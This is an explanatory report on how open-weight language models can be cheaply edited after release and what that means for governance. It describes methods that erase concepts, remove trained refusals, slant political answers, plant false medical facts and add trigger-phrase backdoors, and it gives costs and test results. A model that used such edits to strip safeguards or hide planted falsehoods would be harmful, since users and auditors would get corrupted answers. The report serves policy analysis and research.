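# Cheap local editing of open AI models and what it means for governance

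## Open-weight models and the ways a deployer can change them

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which fragment of text is likely to follow the words so far. Its output depends mostly on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. A chatbot's grammar, its knowledge of aspirin and its tendency to decline certain requests are all stored in the same set of numbers, and nobody can look up a fact there as they would in an encyclopedia. The weights are ordinary computer files, and people can copy them like any others.

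Some companies keep those files on their own servers, so that customers can reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, and its developer is the organisation that trained and released it. Some open-weight models can run on ordinary hardware. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and would normally need more than 55 gigabytes of memory, but according to the explainer *Open-weight AI models*, Meta also offers compressed versions that fit in less than 20 gigabytes and run on a personal computer.

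"Open-weight" models are less open than "open source" ones. Developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, but mostly withhold the training data and training code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### What release allows

A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep its files on site. Researchers can study the model's internal workings. Anyone with some skill can also train it further, which costs far less than developing a new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and says others have adapted open models for uses including minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a coalition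 of developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations that argued in July 2026 that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid dependence on one supplier.

Release is also permanent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Removing a model from a download site deters casual users, but copies remain on other sites and private disks. This matters more as open models get better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

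### From developer to user

Other people or organizations usually handle an open model between its developer and the person typing a question. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) mapped these roles for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. One of their examples is Meditron, a version of Meta's Llama model adapted for medicine. Suppose a clinic downloads Meditron from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and uses it to answer patients' questions. Meta is then the developer, and Llama is the parent model, meaning the released model that someone changed to make a new version. Meditron is the variant, its makers are the modifier, Hugging Face is the host, and the clinic is the deployer, which means whoever runs a model for some use, whether or not they changed it.

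In real chains, the deployer is often also the modifier, and some steps are skipped while others repeat. Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, also runs them for paying customers on its cloud. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), open models often pass through many rounds of modification in several jurisdictions. By August 2026, Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen alone.

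A variant's provenance is the record of which parent model it came from and how someone changed it. For most variants, this record depends on the uploader. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a page of notes with a field for the parent and four possible relations to it: a fine-tune, an add-on, a compressed version or a merger of several models. The site can infer the relation, but the uploader names the parent, and Hugging Face says in its course that the page is optional. A clinic that deploys a variant may therefore not know which model it came from or how it was changed.

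Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of skill and resources: ordinary users, who change no weights; skilled developers, who work with a single server and public tools; professional teams; and actors with resources close to those of the model's original developer. The largest open models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so "cheap" describes small and mid-sized models better than the largest ones. But once a professional team publishes a variant without its safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusal), ordinary users can download it and run it as it is.

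### Content edits and value edits

A content edit changes what information a model has or will give about a subject. For example, a school might want its homework chatbot to leave out contraception. After the edit, the chatbot would still explain cell division and the French Revolution, but when asked about contraception it would change the topic or have no information to give.

A value edit changes what a model favours, condemns or treats as acceptable. For example, a ministry's chatbot might give only correct figures when answering questions about pension reform, but present the government's plan as sensible and the opposition's as a gamble.

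Content edits and value edits overlap. If the ministry's chatbot leaves out every published criticism of the plan, a content edit has affected the values its answers express. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds need different checks. An examiner can compare a content edit with a textbook, but a value edit shows mainly in emphasis and tone, where honest people disagree about what a neutral answer would look like.

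### Four places to make a change

The school can make its change in the written instructions, in an outside filter, in a small add-on file or in the weights themselves. These are broad groupings. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 techniques for altering a finished model and sorts them by criteria such as what changes, how long the change lasts and how much of the model it touches.

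The simplest way for a deployer to change a model's behavior is to add written instructions at the start of every conversation. These might tell the model to avoid discussing contraception and to send pupils to the school nurse. The *Modelfile Reference* for Ollama, a program that runs models on one's own computer, shows how to package such instructions with a model, using a chatbot that plays the character Super Mario as its example. Documents that the system retrieves and adds to the conversation work similarly, since they also change what the model reads without changing the model itself.

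An outside filter is a separate program that checks questions on their way in or answers on their way out. Older filters were trained on thousands of labelled examples and had to be retrained when the policy changed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a filter that applies a policy the deployer writes in ordinary language, then returns a verdict with its reasons. One suggested use is finding posts about cheating on a video-game forum. The school could write its own policy and, if the filter blocked material from the biology syllabus, revise the policy the same afternoon.

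The add-on file, or adapter, holds a small set of extra numbers that the program combines with the parent's weights without changing them. A modifier usually makes an adapter by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The worked example in Hugging Face's *Quicktour* trains about 524,000 new numbers for a Llama model that has 1.2 billion, or 0.04 per cent of the total. For another model, the adapter takes up about 6 megabytes, compared with about 700 for the full weights. A deployer can keep several adapters and switch between them, so the school could load one for pupils and none for teachers.

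Finally, the modifier can change the parent's own weights, either by fine-tuning the whole model or by using an editing method that calculates a targeted change to a few of its tables of numbers. A weight edit is any change made in the parameters, including an add-on, rather than in the instructions or outside filters. Concept erasure is a more ambitious weight edit, meant to remove a whole subject while leaving other abilities intact.

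| Place | Who can see the change | How to undo it | Does it travel with a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The deployer, and anyone who has the packaged copy; users of a website see only the effect | Delete or rewrite the text | Only if someone packages the text with the model |
| Outside filter | Whoever runs it; users may notice a blocked answer | Switch it off or change the policy | Not with the weights alone |
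| Add-on file | Anyone with the file can see that it exists, though not what it does | Unload it | As a separate small file, useless without its parent |
| The weights themselves | Someone holding both parent and variant can confirm that the numbers differ; users cannot | Return to a clean copy of the parent, or train again | Always |

The distinctions between the rows are not fixed. Hugging Face also documents how to merge an add-on into the parent, which leaves one set of weights and no separate file to notice. The school that made the edit can easily go back to a clean parent, but this is much harder for a deployer three steps down the chain who was never told which model the parent was. A pupil cannot switch off the school's filter, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model itself.

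Fine-tuning rewrites the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and the original training has already given the model the slant of its data. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives these reasons for rejecting the view that fine-tuning is a filter over a neutral model. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. In the company's own app, filters on the server interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Training has also put refusals and official positions into the weights. A firm that downloads the model therefore avoids the server filters but still gets the restrictions in the weights, perhaps without its customers ever finding out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this problem "censorship leakage".

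### The same technique in different hands

Where a deployer changes a model does not show why they changed it. A hospital may fine-tune a model on clinical notes so that it uses the right abbreviations. A censor can fine-tune one on approved answers about a massacre, and a criminal can use convincing imitations of bank letters. All three can use the same software and the same kind of computer, and the resulting files look alike. Even removing refusals has legitimate uses, since a toxicologist may need a model that will discuss overdoses. A ban on fine-tuning would restrict the hospital most, because it is the most likely to comply.

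Good intentions do not guarantee a harmless edit either. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish misuse, which is deliberate, from reckless use, which results from poor information or poor judgement. The school in the example means well, but if its edit accidentally removed advice on infections too, a pupil who needed that advice would still go without it.

### Auditability, fragmentation and misuse

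Cheap local editing raises three questions for governance, and each has a different answer when one company hosts the model for everyone.

A modified model is auditable if outsiders can learn what the modifier changed. Auditors have access to the weights in a white-box audit, but in a black-box audit they can only ask the model questions and read its answers. With a hosted model, a regulator at least knows which company holds the weights, the instructions and the filters, but the public sees only the replies and cannot tell which of the three shaped an answer.

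Fragmentation is the risk that variants of a model may drift so far apart that a safety test of the parent, or a fact a user got from one version, no longer holds for another. An older parallel is country withholding, in which internet platforms hide an item from users in one country but leave it visible elsewhere. A company that hosts its model can keep all its customers on one version and correct it for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. Casper and colleagues observe that no such reversal is possible for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

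Misuse covers the harm a modifier can do on purpose. The most familiar form is removing a model's safeguards, and the model's tamper resistance is how much effort that takes. A modifier can also erase protective knowledge, which keeps users safe, such as drug warnings or the signs of a scam. Users are unlikely to notice that a warning is missing if they never knew to expect it. A host can watch for suspicious use and close the account, whereas the developer of an open-weight model generally cannot see who is running a copy or how they have changed it. Customers can still persuade a hosted model to ignore its safeguards, and some hosts let them fine-tune it, but this happens on the host's machines, where the host can monitor it.

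## What editing experiments show about cost, precision and side effects

Anyone who edits a model on their own machine has to ask what resources the edit takes and what else it changes. Both questions are easiest to follow in the smallest kind of edit to the weights, which changes a single fact.

### Changing one fact

Each layer of a language model multiplies lists of numbers, called vectors, by tables of numbers, called matrices. One part of the layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, behaves roughly like a look-up table. When the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, a matrix W in the MLP receives a vector k, called the key, that stands for the subject. The matrix turns k into another vector, Wk, called the value, which makes words such as "Paris" more likely. To change the fact, the modifier needs W to return a different value v for the same key, one that makes "Rome" more likely.

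The modifier runs a few sentences about the Tower through the model and records k, then adjusts v by trial until the model finishes the sentence with "Rome". The rest is one line of algebra:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the gap between the value the modifier wants and the value the matrix gives now. The symbol kᵀ is the key written as a row, so multiplying the column v − Wk by kᵀ produces a table of the same shape as W. Dividing by kᵀk, the squared length of the key, scales this table so that multiplying it by k gives exactly v − Wk, and W′k therefore equals v. Mathematicians call such a change rank-one because every row of the added table is a multiple of the same vector.

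The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key q, the output changes by (v − Wk) times kᵀq / (kᵀk), where kᵀq measures how much k and q overlap. If they don't overlap, the output for q stays the same.

For example, let W be the two-dimensional identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended, and the unrelated key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return itself, now returns (0, 1.4). It overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so it received 60 per cent of the edit that the modifier meant for (1, 0).

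Real keys are much longer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in several of the experiments below, each key has 9,216 numbers, so the keys of unrelated subjects can overlap very little. Related subjects tend to share directions, so an edit to the Eiffel Tower is more likely to disturb the Louvre than photosynthesis. An edit can also fail to change facts that should change with it, because their keys may barely overlap with the edited one. The model can then say the Tower is in Rome but still tell visitors to take the Paris Métro to it.

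ROME, the method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, adds a correction for the first problem. They collected many keys from ordinary text and summarised them in a covariance matrix C, which records the directions that keys commonly take. Then they replaced kᵀ in the formula with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

This change disturbs the outputs for the collected keys less, measured by squared error, than any other change that makes k return v. Suppose that ordinary text in the two-dimensional example produces the key (0.6, 0.8) constantly and (0, 1) almost never. The corrected matrix then has rows close to (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The edit still works, and (0.6, 0.8) returns itself again. But (0, 1), which the plain formula left alone, now returns (0.75, 0.25). The correction has moved the damage to keys that ordinary text rarely produces, which helps most users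 but hurts somebody with an unusual question.

### Removing a whole subject

A fact editor represents knowledge as triples of subject, relation and object. To remove a model's knowledge of uranium this way, someone would have to list every triple about uranium that the model contains. Concept erasure is meant to remove that knowledge without such a list.

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, used the model as its own judge. Their method, ELM, takes texts on the subject and compares how likely the model makes each next word under two headings, one announcing an expert on the subject and the other a novice. It then sets a target in which the expert's words lose probability and the novice's gain it:

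P_erased(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η

The number η sets the strength of the edit. The team trained a small adapter on a few early layers until the model matched this target, and used texts on other subjects to keep the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

Their main test was a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and computer security, where guessing scores 25 per cent. On Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the biology score fell from 64.4 to 29.7 per cent. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 56.6, but it dropped much further when either of the recipe's two safeguards was removed. Without the texts on other subjects, MMLU fell to 23.6, no better than guessing. When the team trained the layers in full instead of through an adapter, it fell to 45.2.

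ELM also slightly reduced accuracy on harmless subjects close to the target, and the edited model sometimes rambled. When a test question asked which pathogen forms abscesses and can relapse after antimicrobial treatment, the edited Zephyr replied with a monologue about herpes and Alcoholics Anonymous. That answer counts as successful erasure under the test, though a doctor would consider it a side effect. No algorithm can settle the boundary between "hazardous biology" and medicine.

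ELM changes a model's output without first finding where the knowledge is stored. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that tries to find it. An MLP layer builds its output by adding up thousands of stored vectors in varying amounts, and a single vector often mixes several ideas. PISCES passes each vector through a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites it as a sum of "features", most of which stand for one recognisable idea. To find the features for Harry Potter, the team checked which words each feature makes more or less likely, kept those that affected many words from the books, and inspected the selection by hand. PISCES then picks the stored vectors in which those features are strong, pushes the features below zero, and writes the rebuilt vectors back into the model without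 fine-tuning.

The team erased eleven concepts, including golf, guns and uranium, from Gemma 2 2B and from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. For each concept, they asked 50 open questions about it and further questions about related topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target was Harry Potter. They also ran a relearning test, fine-tuning the edited model on text about the concept with any answers to the test questions removed. If the score recovered, the edit had only hidden the knowledge.

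The experiment compared PISCES with ELM, RMU, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. RMU is a form of fine-tuning that scrambles the model's internal activity on texts about the target. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are fact editors that build on ROME and can make many edits at once. In the table, 100 is the unedited model's score, and each cell gives Gemma's result first and Llama's second.

| Method | Target questions still right | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge (MMLU) | Target questions right after relearning |
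|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

The fact editors show what happens when overlapping edits pile up. On Gemma they cost the model about 60 per cent of its score on neighbouring subjects and more than 40 per cent of its general knowledge. (MEMIT's good relearning figure on Gemma probably owes something to this, since a badly damaged model also relearns badly.)

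PISCES performs best, but on Llama its lead over RMU before relearning is too small to be meaningful. The gap is larger after relearning, when RMU's model regains 93 per cent of its old score and PISCES's model regains 65 per cent. Even 65 per cent is a lot for a subject the method was meant to erase. PISCES also depends on the autoencoder having isolated a clean feature for the concept. It did well on golf and baseball but worse on uranium, for which the autoencoder had no clean feature.

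Llama fully recovered the knowledge ELM had removed, but ELM's inventors, Gandikota and colleagues, found only partial recovery in Zephyr. When they retrained the edited model on the original biology texts, its score rose from 29.7 to 42.2 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before editing. The two teams used different models, subjects and training texts, so both results could be right, but anyone modifying a model should not count on recovery being only partial.

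### Knowledge that survives the edit

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that erased knowledge comes back so easily because earlier methods edited too few of the model's parts. Before any layer runs, the model looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The embedding for "Hogwarts" already contains a good deal of information about Harry Potter.

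Their method, EMBER, starts from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. It breaks down the embeddings of all the tokens in those sentences into shared directions, in such a way that only 1 per cent of the tokens use any given direction. A direction counts as a candidate if concept-only tokens use it at least twice as heavily, on average, as neutral ones, and a language model then checks whether its tokens really fit the concept. For each affected token t, EMBER subtracts the concept's share from the embedding e:

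e_t ← e_t − δ · (the sum of the concept directions in e_t)

With δ = 1 it subtracts exactly the share it found. Larger values often worked better, and the team tried values up to 200.

The team tested EMBER on the same two models with 18 concepts and four-option questions. The unedited Llama answered 84.4 per cent correctly. EMBER alone reduced that to 45.8, and combining it with a matching edit to the MLP layers reduced it to 29.1, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Adding random noise of matched size to the same embeddings left the score at 76.9, so the direction of the edit matters as well as its size. After relearning, the model with the combined edit scored 35 per cent, while the model edited by RMU recovered to 70 and the one edited by CRISP, another fine-tuning method, to 76.

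The combined edit also made Llama worse at neighbouring subjects. Its score on these fell from 92.4 to 76.4 per cent on multiple-choice questions, and from 79.3 to 56.1 per cent on open questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself. The open questions are the better guide to what users would notice, because people rarely give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from.

PISCES, which two of EMBER's three authors helped develop, also did worse when the question format changed. On eight of the concepts, a Llama edited with PISCES answered only 5.3 per cent of open questions about the target correctly, but it still picked the right option in 51.5 per cent of multiple-choice questions, down from 86.2 per cent before the edit. The edited model could often recognise the right answer even though it could rarely produce it. Its accuracy on open questions about neighbouring subjects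 fell from 78.5 to 40.0 per cent, far worse than in the original PISCES paper. This was partly because Suslik and colleagues had tuned the settings for multiple choice. When they tuned for open questions instead, Gemma kept 60.2 per cent of its answers on neighbouring subjects correct, rather than 42.0 per cent.

EMBER changes very few embeddings, at most 174 in Llama, or 0.136 per cent of its vocabulary. The damage usually stays close to the target. After EMBER erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry. After it erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model still described the scent of a rose normally, but it defined romance as a style of music and fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. The user gets a broken answer to a harmless question and has no sign that an edit about Valentine's Day caused it, whereas a filter would have visibly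 blocked the request.

EMBER found its tokens in the English Wikipedia, and the paper warns that the edit would not suppress the same concept when a user asks in another language. Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM only in English. A deployer serving a bilingual country could therefore erase a subject for users of one language and leave it intact for users of the other.

### Changing what a model favours

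A value edit has no single correct answer to replace, so activation steering uses a contrast between answers that show the desired trait and answers that do not. The modifier generates many answers, sorts them into these two groups, averages the model's internal activity over each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding the result, called a steering vector, to the model's activity while it writes pushes its answers toward the trait.

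This kind of steering needs no training and leaves the weights unchanged, so the edit is part of the software that runs the model rather than the model file. It is also imprecise, because it applies the same adjustment whether or not the trait is relevant to the sentence.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turned steering vectors into weight edits. Their method looks separately at each attention head (a part of the model that carries information between words) and at each neuron in the MLP layers. It measures how closely the component's average output lines up with the steering vector v. Components that line up get reinforced, those that oppose it get weakened, and those with little connection stay as they are. The change to each matrix has the same column-times-row form as the fact edit:

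ΔW = λ · v̂k̂ᵀ, where k̂ points along Wᵀv

The column v̂ limits the change to the trait's direction. The row k̂ makes the change strongest on inputs where the component already affects the trait, and λ is the strength warranted for that component.

The team tried this on three traits, using six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared Steer2Edit with the best steering method at equal performance on unrelated tasks. It did 9.8 per cent better on preferring true statements to plausible false ones and 17.2 per cent better on refusing harmful requests, and it cut the length of written-out reasoning by 12.2 per cent more. Truthfulness and refusal depended mainly on a few attention heads, whereas reasoning length depended on neurons spread across many layers. Steering at a single layer barely shortened the reasoning, which fits that finding.

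None of these traits is a political opinion. But the method only needs two sets of answers, and a ministry could easily make one that praises its pension reform and one that criticises it. Editing a model this way would probably have some effect, but the side effects on related opinions are unknown.

The best evidence on political slant comes from further training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues continued training the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Chinese news text. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, an article in *Fortune*, that they chose this model because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. According to published notes on the paper, the team trained adapters rather than the full weights, repeated the experiment on Llama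 3.1, and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were more favourable.

The team trained separate versions on three collections of documents: state-scripted news, other state-controlled media, and CulturaX, a general collection of web text that served as a control. They asked each version about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a baseline Llama 2 trained to follow instructions but given none of the extra training. A score of 50 per cent would mean no difference.

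After retraining on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model answered yes, but the model retrained on 64,000 documents called China democratic and cited the party's concept of "people's democracy".

All three collections, including the general web text, made the answers more favourable, as the companion page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows. Some of the shift from 50 to 80 per cent therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the effect of state scripting is only the margin over the control. The score also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer adjective counts as much as a reversal.

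Waight and colleagues found that the change also spread from Chinese to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. Someone who wanted to slant a model's answers for one national audience would also have slanted them somewhat for another.

In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, the researchers caution that none of their six studies alone could prove that state control of the media shapes commercial chatbots. That caution matters less for the narrower question of whether a few thousand documents can bias an open model. The training experiment is direct evidence on that question because the researchers controlled the training documents.

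### Price and precision

Erasing a concept from a model takes little computing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that PISCES needs 5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations to do this for Gemma and 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for Llama, which a data-centre graphics card can perform in a few seconds. ELM and RMU need roughly five to ten times as many. Erasing ten concepts with PISCES takes hardly more computing than erasing one, because it searches through the features only once. These figures exclude training the autoencoders, which takes a lot of computing but had already been done by other researchers for both models.

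Suslik and colleagues timed their edits on a single GPU, an Nvidia L40S for Gemma and an H100 for Llama. EMBER took about 7 seconds to find a concept in Gemma and 18 in Llama, then about one second to apply the edit. RMU took 11 to 21 seconds and CRISP about a minute. EMBER needed about 1 gigabyte of working memory, whereas the fine-tuning methods needed 26 to 45, more than most home computers have.

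Finding good settings takes much longer than the edit itself. Trying the full range of settings took 9 to 10 minutes for EMBER, about an hour for RMU and more than two hours for CRISP. None of these teams gives a price, but if an H100 rents for $3 an hour, even the CRISP search costs about $7. The state-media training would cost a similar amount, since 6,400 documents would take very roughly an hour or two on one card, assuming about a thousand tokens per document.

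Most of EMBER's tuning time goes on testing. The team also had to prepare 200 questions per concept, half of them about neighbouring subjects, to learn what the edit had broken. Someone who skips this work can finish in under a minute but won't know what else changed. Careless editing is therefore the quickest option, which probably matters more for governance than the differences between methods.

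On this evidence, these methods are all cheap but vary in precision. A single-fact edit is precise if the modifier cares only about that statement and not about what follows from it. Steer2Edit is fairly precise for the traits tested. PISCES and EMBER can be selective, but they also remove some related knowledge and leave part of the target behind. Using fact editors to remove a whole subject is crude. Training on many slanted documents reliably slants the model, but it is also crude because the modifier has little control over which answers change, or in which languages. A crude method is often good enough, for example when a deployer wants a friendlier tone toward the government, but making a medical chatbot forget a single outdated guideline takes precision.

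### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, which can be modified on one graphics card. The best evidence on larger models comes from ELM, which Gandikota and colleagues used to cut the biology score of Qwen2.5-32B from 82.7 to about 33 per cent and that of Llama 3 70B from 82.4 to between 32 and 34. This lowered the models' MMLU scores by 2 to 2.5 points. Smaller models needed extra training to stay fluent when the erased subject came up, but the large ones did not. The team ran its relearning test on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, so how well the erasure lasts in a 70-billion-parameter model is still unknown.

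PISCES is harder to apply to other models. It needs a sparse autoencoder for every MLP layer, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B because other researchers had already published full sets for them. Anyone modifying a model without a published set would first have to pay to train one. EMBER needs no autoencoder, so it should be easier to apply elsewhere. Both methods removed more from Llama than from Gemma, but two models from different companies are not enough to establish a trend with size. PISCES's edit also wore off more in the larger model.

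Many of the largest open-weight models pass each word through only some of their many parallel MLPs, known as experts. Knowledge of one subject may therefore be stored in several experts, and an editor would have to find it in each. The main results above come from models without this design.

The 80 per cent figure from the state-media experiment may not apply to newer models or to other amounts of data. It comes from training Llama 2, a 2023 model, on 6,400 documents. The team chose Llama 2 because its training data included so little of the material, and a few thousand documents can easily set the tone on a subject the training data barely covered. A recent model already trained on millions of pages about Chinese politics, from many points of view, may take more documents to shift. The repeat on Llama 3.1 does suggest that the effect is not peculiar to one old model.

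## What experiments show about misuse and its prevention

### Three meanings of erased safety knowledge

"Erasing safety-relevant knowledge" can describe edits with opposite effects. A developer who removes details of dangerous pathogens before release makes the model safer. Someone who removes trained refusals leaves the model's knowledge intact but makes all of it available on request. Someone who removes protective knowledge produces a model that answers fluently and without refusing but leaves its users less protected.

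Gandikota and colleagues designed ELM to remove hazardous knowledge, but the relearning tests in the previous section show how easily such knowledge can return. Plentiful and consistent evidence shows that refusals can be removed from open-weight models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this on 21 models and succeeded with every one, with little loss of general ability.

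Researchers have studied protective knowledge, such as drug warnings, much less. None of the studies below ran the most direct experiment, which would be to delete these warnings from a finished model and measure what its users then failed to learn. Of the two that come closest, one trained models that never learned medicine, and the other replaced true medical facts with false ones.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on text with the medical words hidden, then asked the largest models health questions that people often search for. The filtered model's answers were correct about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model's (one chart shows a gap of up to twenty times), though it handled ordinary requests about as well.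 It still answered the health questions, but it called bone cysts a type of bacteria and said that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

A model without protective knowledge may give a worried user a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford's method requires training a new model, so it is no use to someone who wants to remove this knowledge cheaply. The cheap alternative would be to erase the concept from an existing model, as was done with golf and uranium. Those methods don't restrict the choice of subject, so an edit aimed at drug warnings would probably work about as well, with similar damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects.

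### The argument that editing is dangerous

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that knowledge editing poses serious safety risks because edits take little compute and are effective, hard to notice and easy to share.

Edits take little time. Youssef and colleagues cite timings for changing ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model: almost 170 seconds with MEMIT, and under 7 seconds with MEND, which first requires training an auxiliary network. Free software libraries come with worked examples, so editing also requires little programming skill.

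They are also effective for changing only a few facts. On GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, ROME scored 99.8 per cent for producing the new answer and 88.1 per cent when the question was reworded. The methods work less well for bigger jobs. Youssef and colleagues concede that some single ROME edits wreck a model, and that a long series of edits makes it forget the earlier ones and eventually much else. They reply that improved versions of ROME avoid the collapses and that other kinds of editor seem free of such problems so far. Their reply is more convincing for single edits than for long series, because the newer fact editors in the previous section still did heavy damage when they removed whole subjects.

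Youssef and colleagues call an edit "stealthy" when it leaves unrelated answers alone, so the model still does well on standard tests. This description fits factual edits better than value edits. They cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues planted one sexist sentence in Llama 3, and the model became more biased in most of the other categories they measured, which included race, religion and disability. An ordinary bias test might well catch that model. It would be less likely to catch an edit that acts only when a trigger phrase appears, as in the paper's example of a bank's model that approves any loan application containing the phrase. Users would struggle to notice either kind of edit, since most people would attribute one strange answer to the usual unreliability of chatbots.

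Malicious variants of a model are easy to share because Hugging Face does not check uploaders' descriptions and a variant can have a name close to the original's. It is harder to judge how many people they would reach. Most people use hosted chatbots, which outsiders cannot edit. Youssef and colleagues respond that journalists and privacy-conscious organisations often prefer local models and can pass errors on to large audiences. But every malicious use in their overview is a laboratory demonstration, which shows that such misuse is possible but not how often it happens.

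Unedited models already contain biases and mistakes, but Youssef and colleagues argue that an edit can target one subject and so escape tests that look for general patterns. That seems right for factual edits.

### Planting false medical facts

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) tested such edits on four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and the medical model Meditron. The researchers used the rank-one formula from the previous section to plant false statements, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar instead of high. Each edit changed a single matrix, about 1.1 per cent of the model's weights. GPT-4o helped to write the test set, which covered 1,025 facts. A doctor checked 50 entries and found 47 fully consistent with the intended falsehood.

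After an edit, the model was more likely to produce the false statement and less likely to produce the true one, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The falsehood also appeared in longer answers. After an edit linked nitroprusside, a drug for lowering blood pressure, to high blood sugar, GPT-J presented it as a treatment for high blood sugar in several other contexts.

The edits did not change the models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. This is weak evidence that the edits are hard to detect, because perplexity averages over many words and one wrong dose would barely change it. A more informative check used unrelated prompts, and the rank-one edits disturbed fewer of those answers than fine-tuning on the falsehoods did.

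The team also wrote 1,048 false statements matched to questions from the US medical licensing exam. With these planted, Llama 3 answered 36 per cent of the questions differently. That figure includes every changed answer, whether or not it was wrong. The false statements also targeted the questions in the test, and no doctors or patients took part, so the figure is no guide to how often a doctor using an edited model would get bad advice.

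Han and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that doubles the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), and one that calls aspirin safe for all children despite the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare but life-threatening condition. Both edits overwrite safety information instead of deleting it. A deletion could be harder to discover because an answer that leaves out a warning may contain no false statement, such as a wrong dose, for a pharmacist to spot.

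Later work looks at other ways of corrupting medical models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers manipulated prompts and fine-tuning, and the review *Generative AI and health misinformation* cites experiments by Alber and colleagues in which poisoned training data corrupted the models.

### Defences added after training

Developers who publish a model's weights want its safeguards to survive further training. Researchers often measure this survival in training steps, in each of which the model processes a small batch of text and its weights shift slightly. Inventors of new defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples or more, but Casper and colleagues found that the best results under independent testing were only around several hundred steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly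 capable open-weight AI systems* states that a few dozen examples can undo current methods in minutes.

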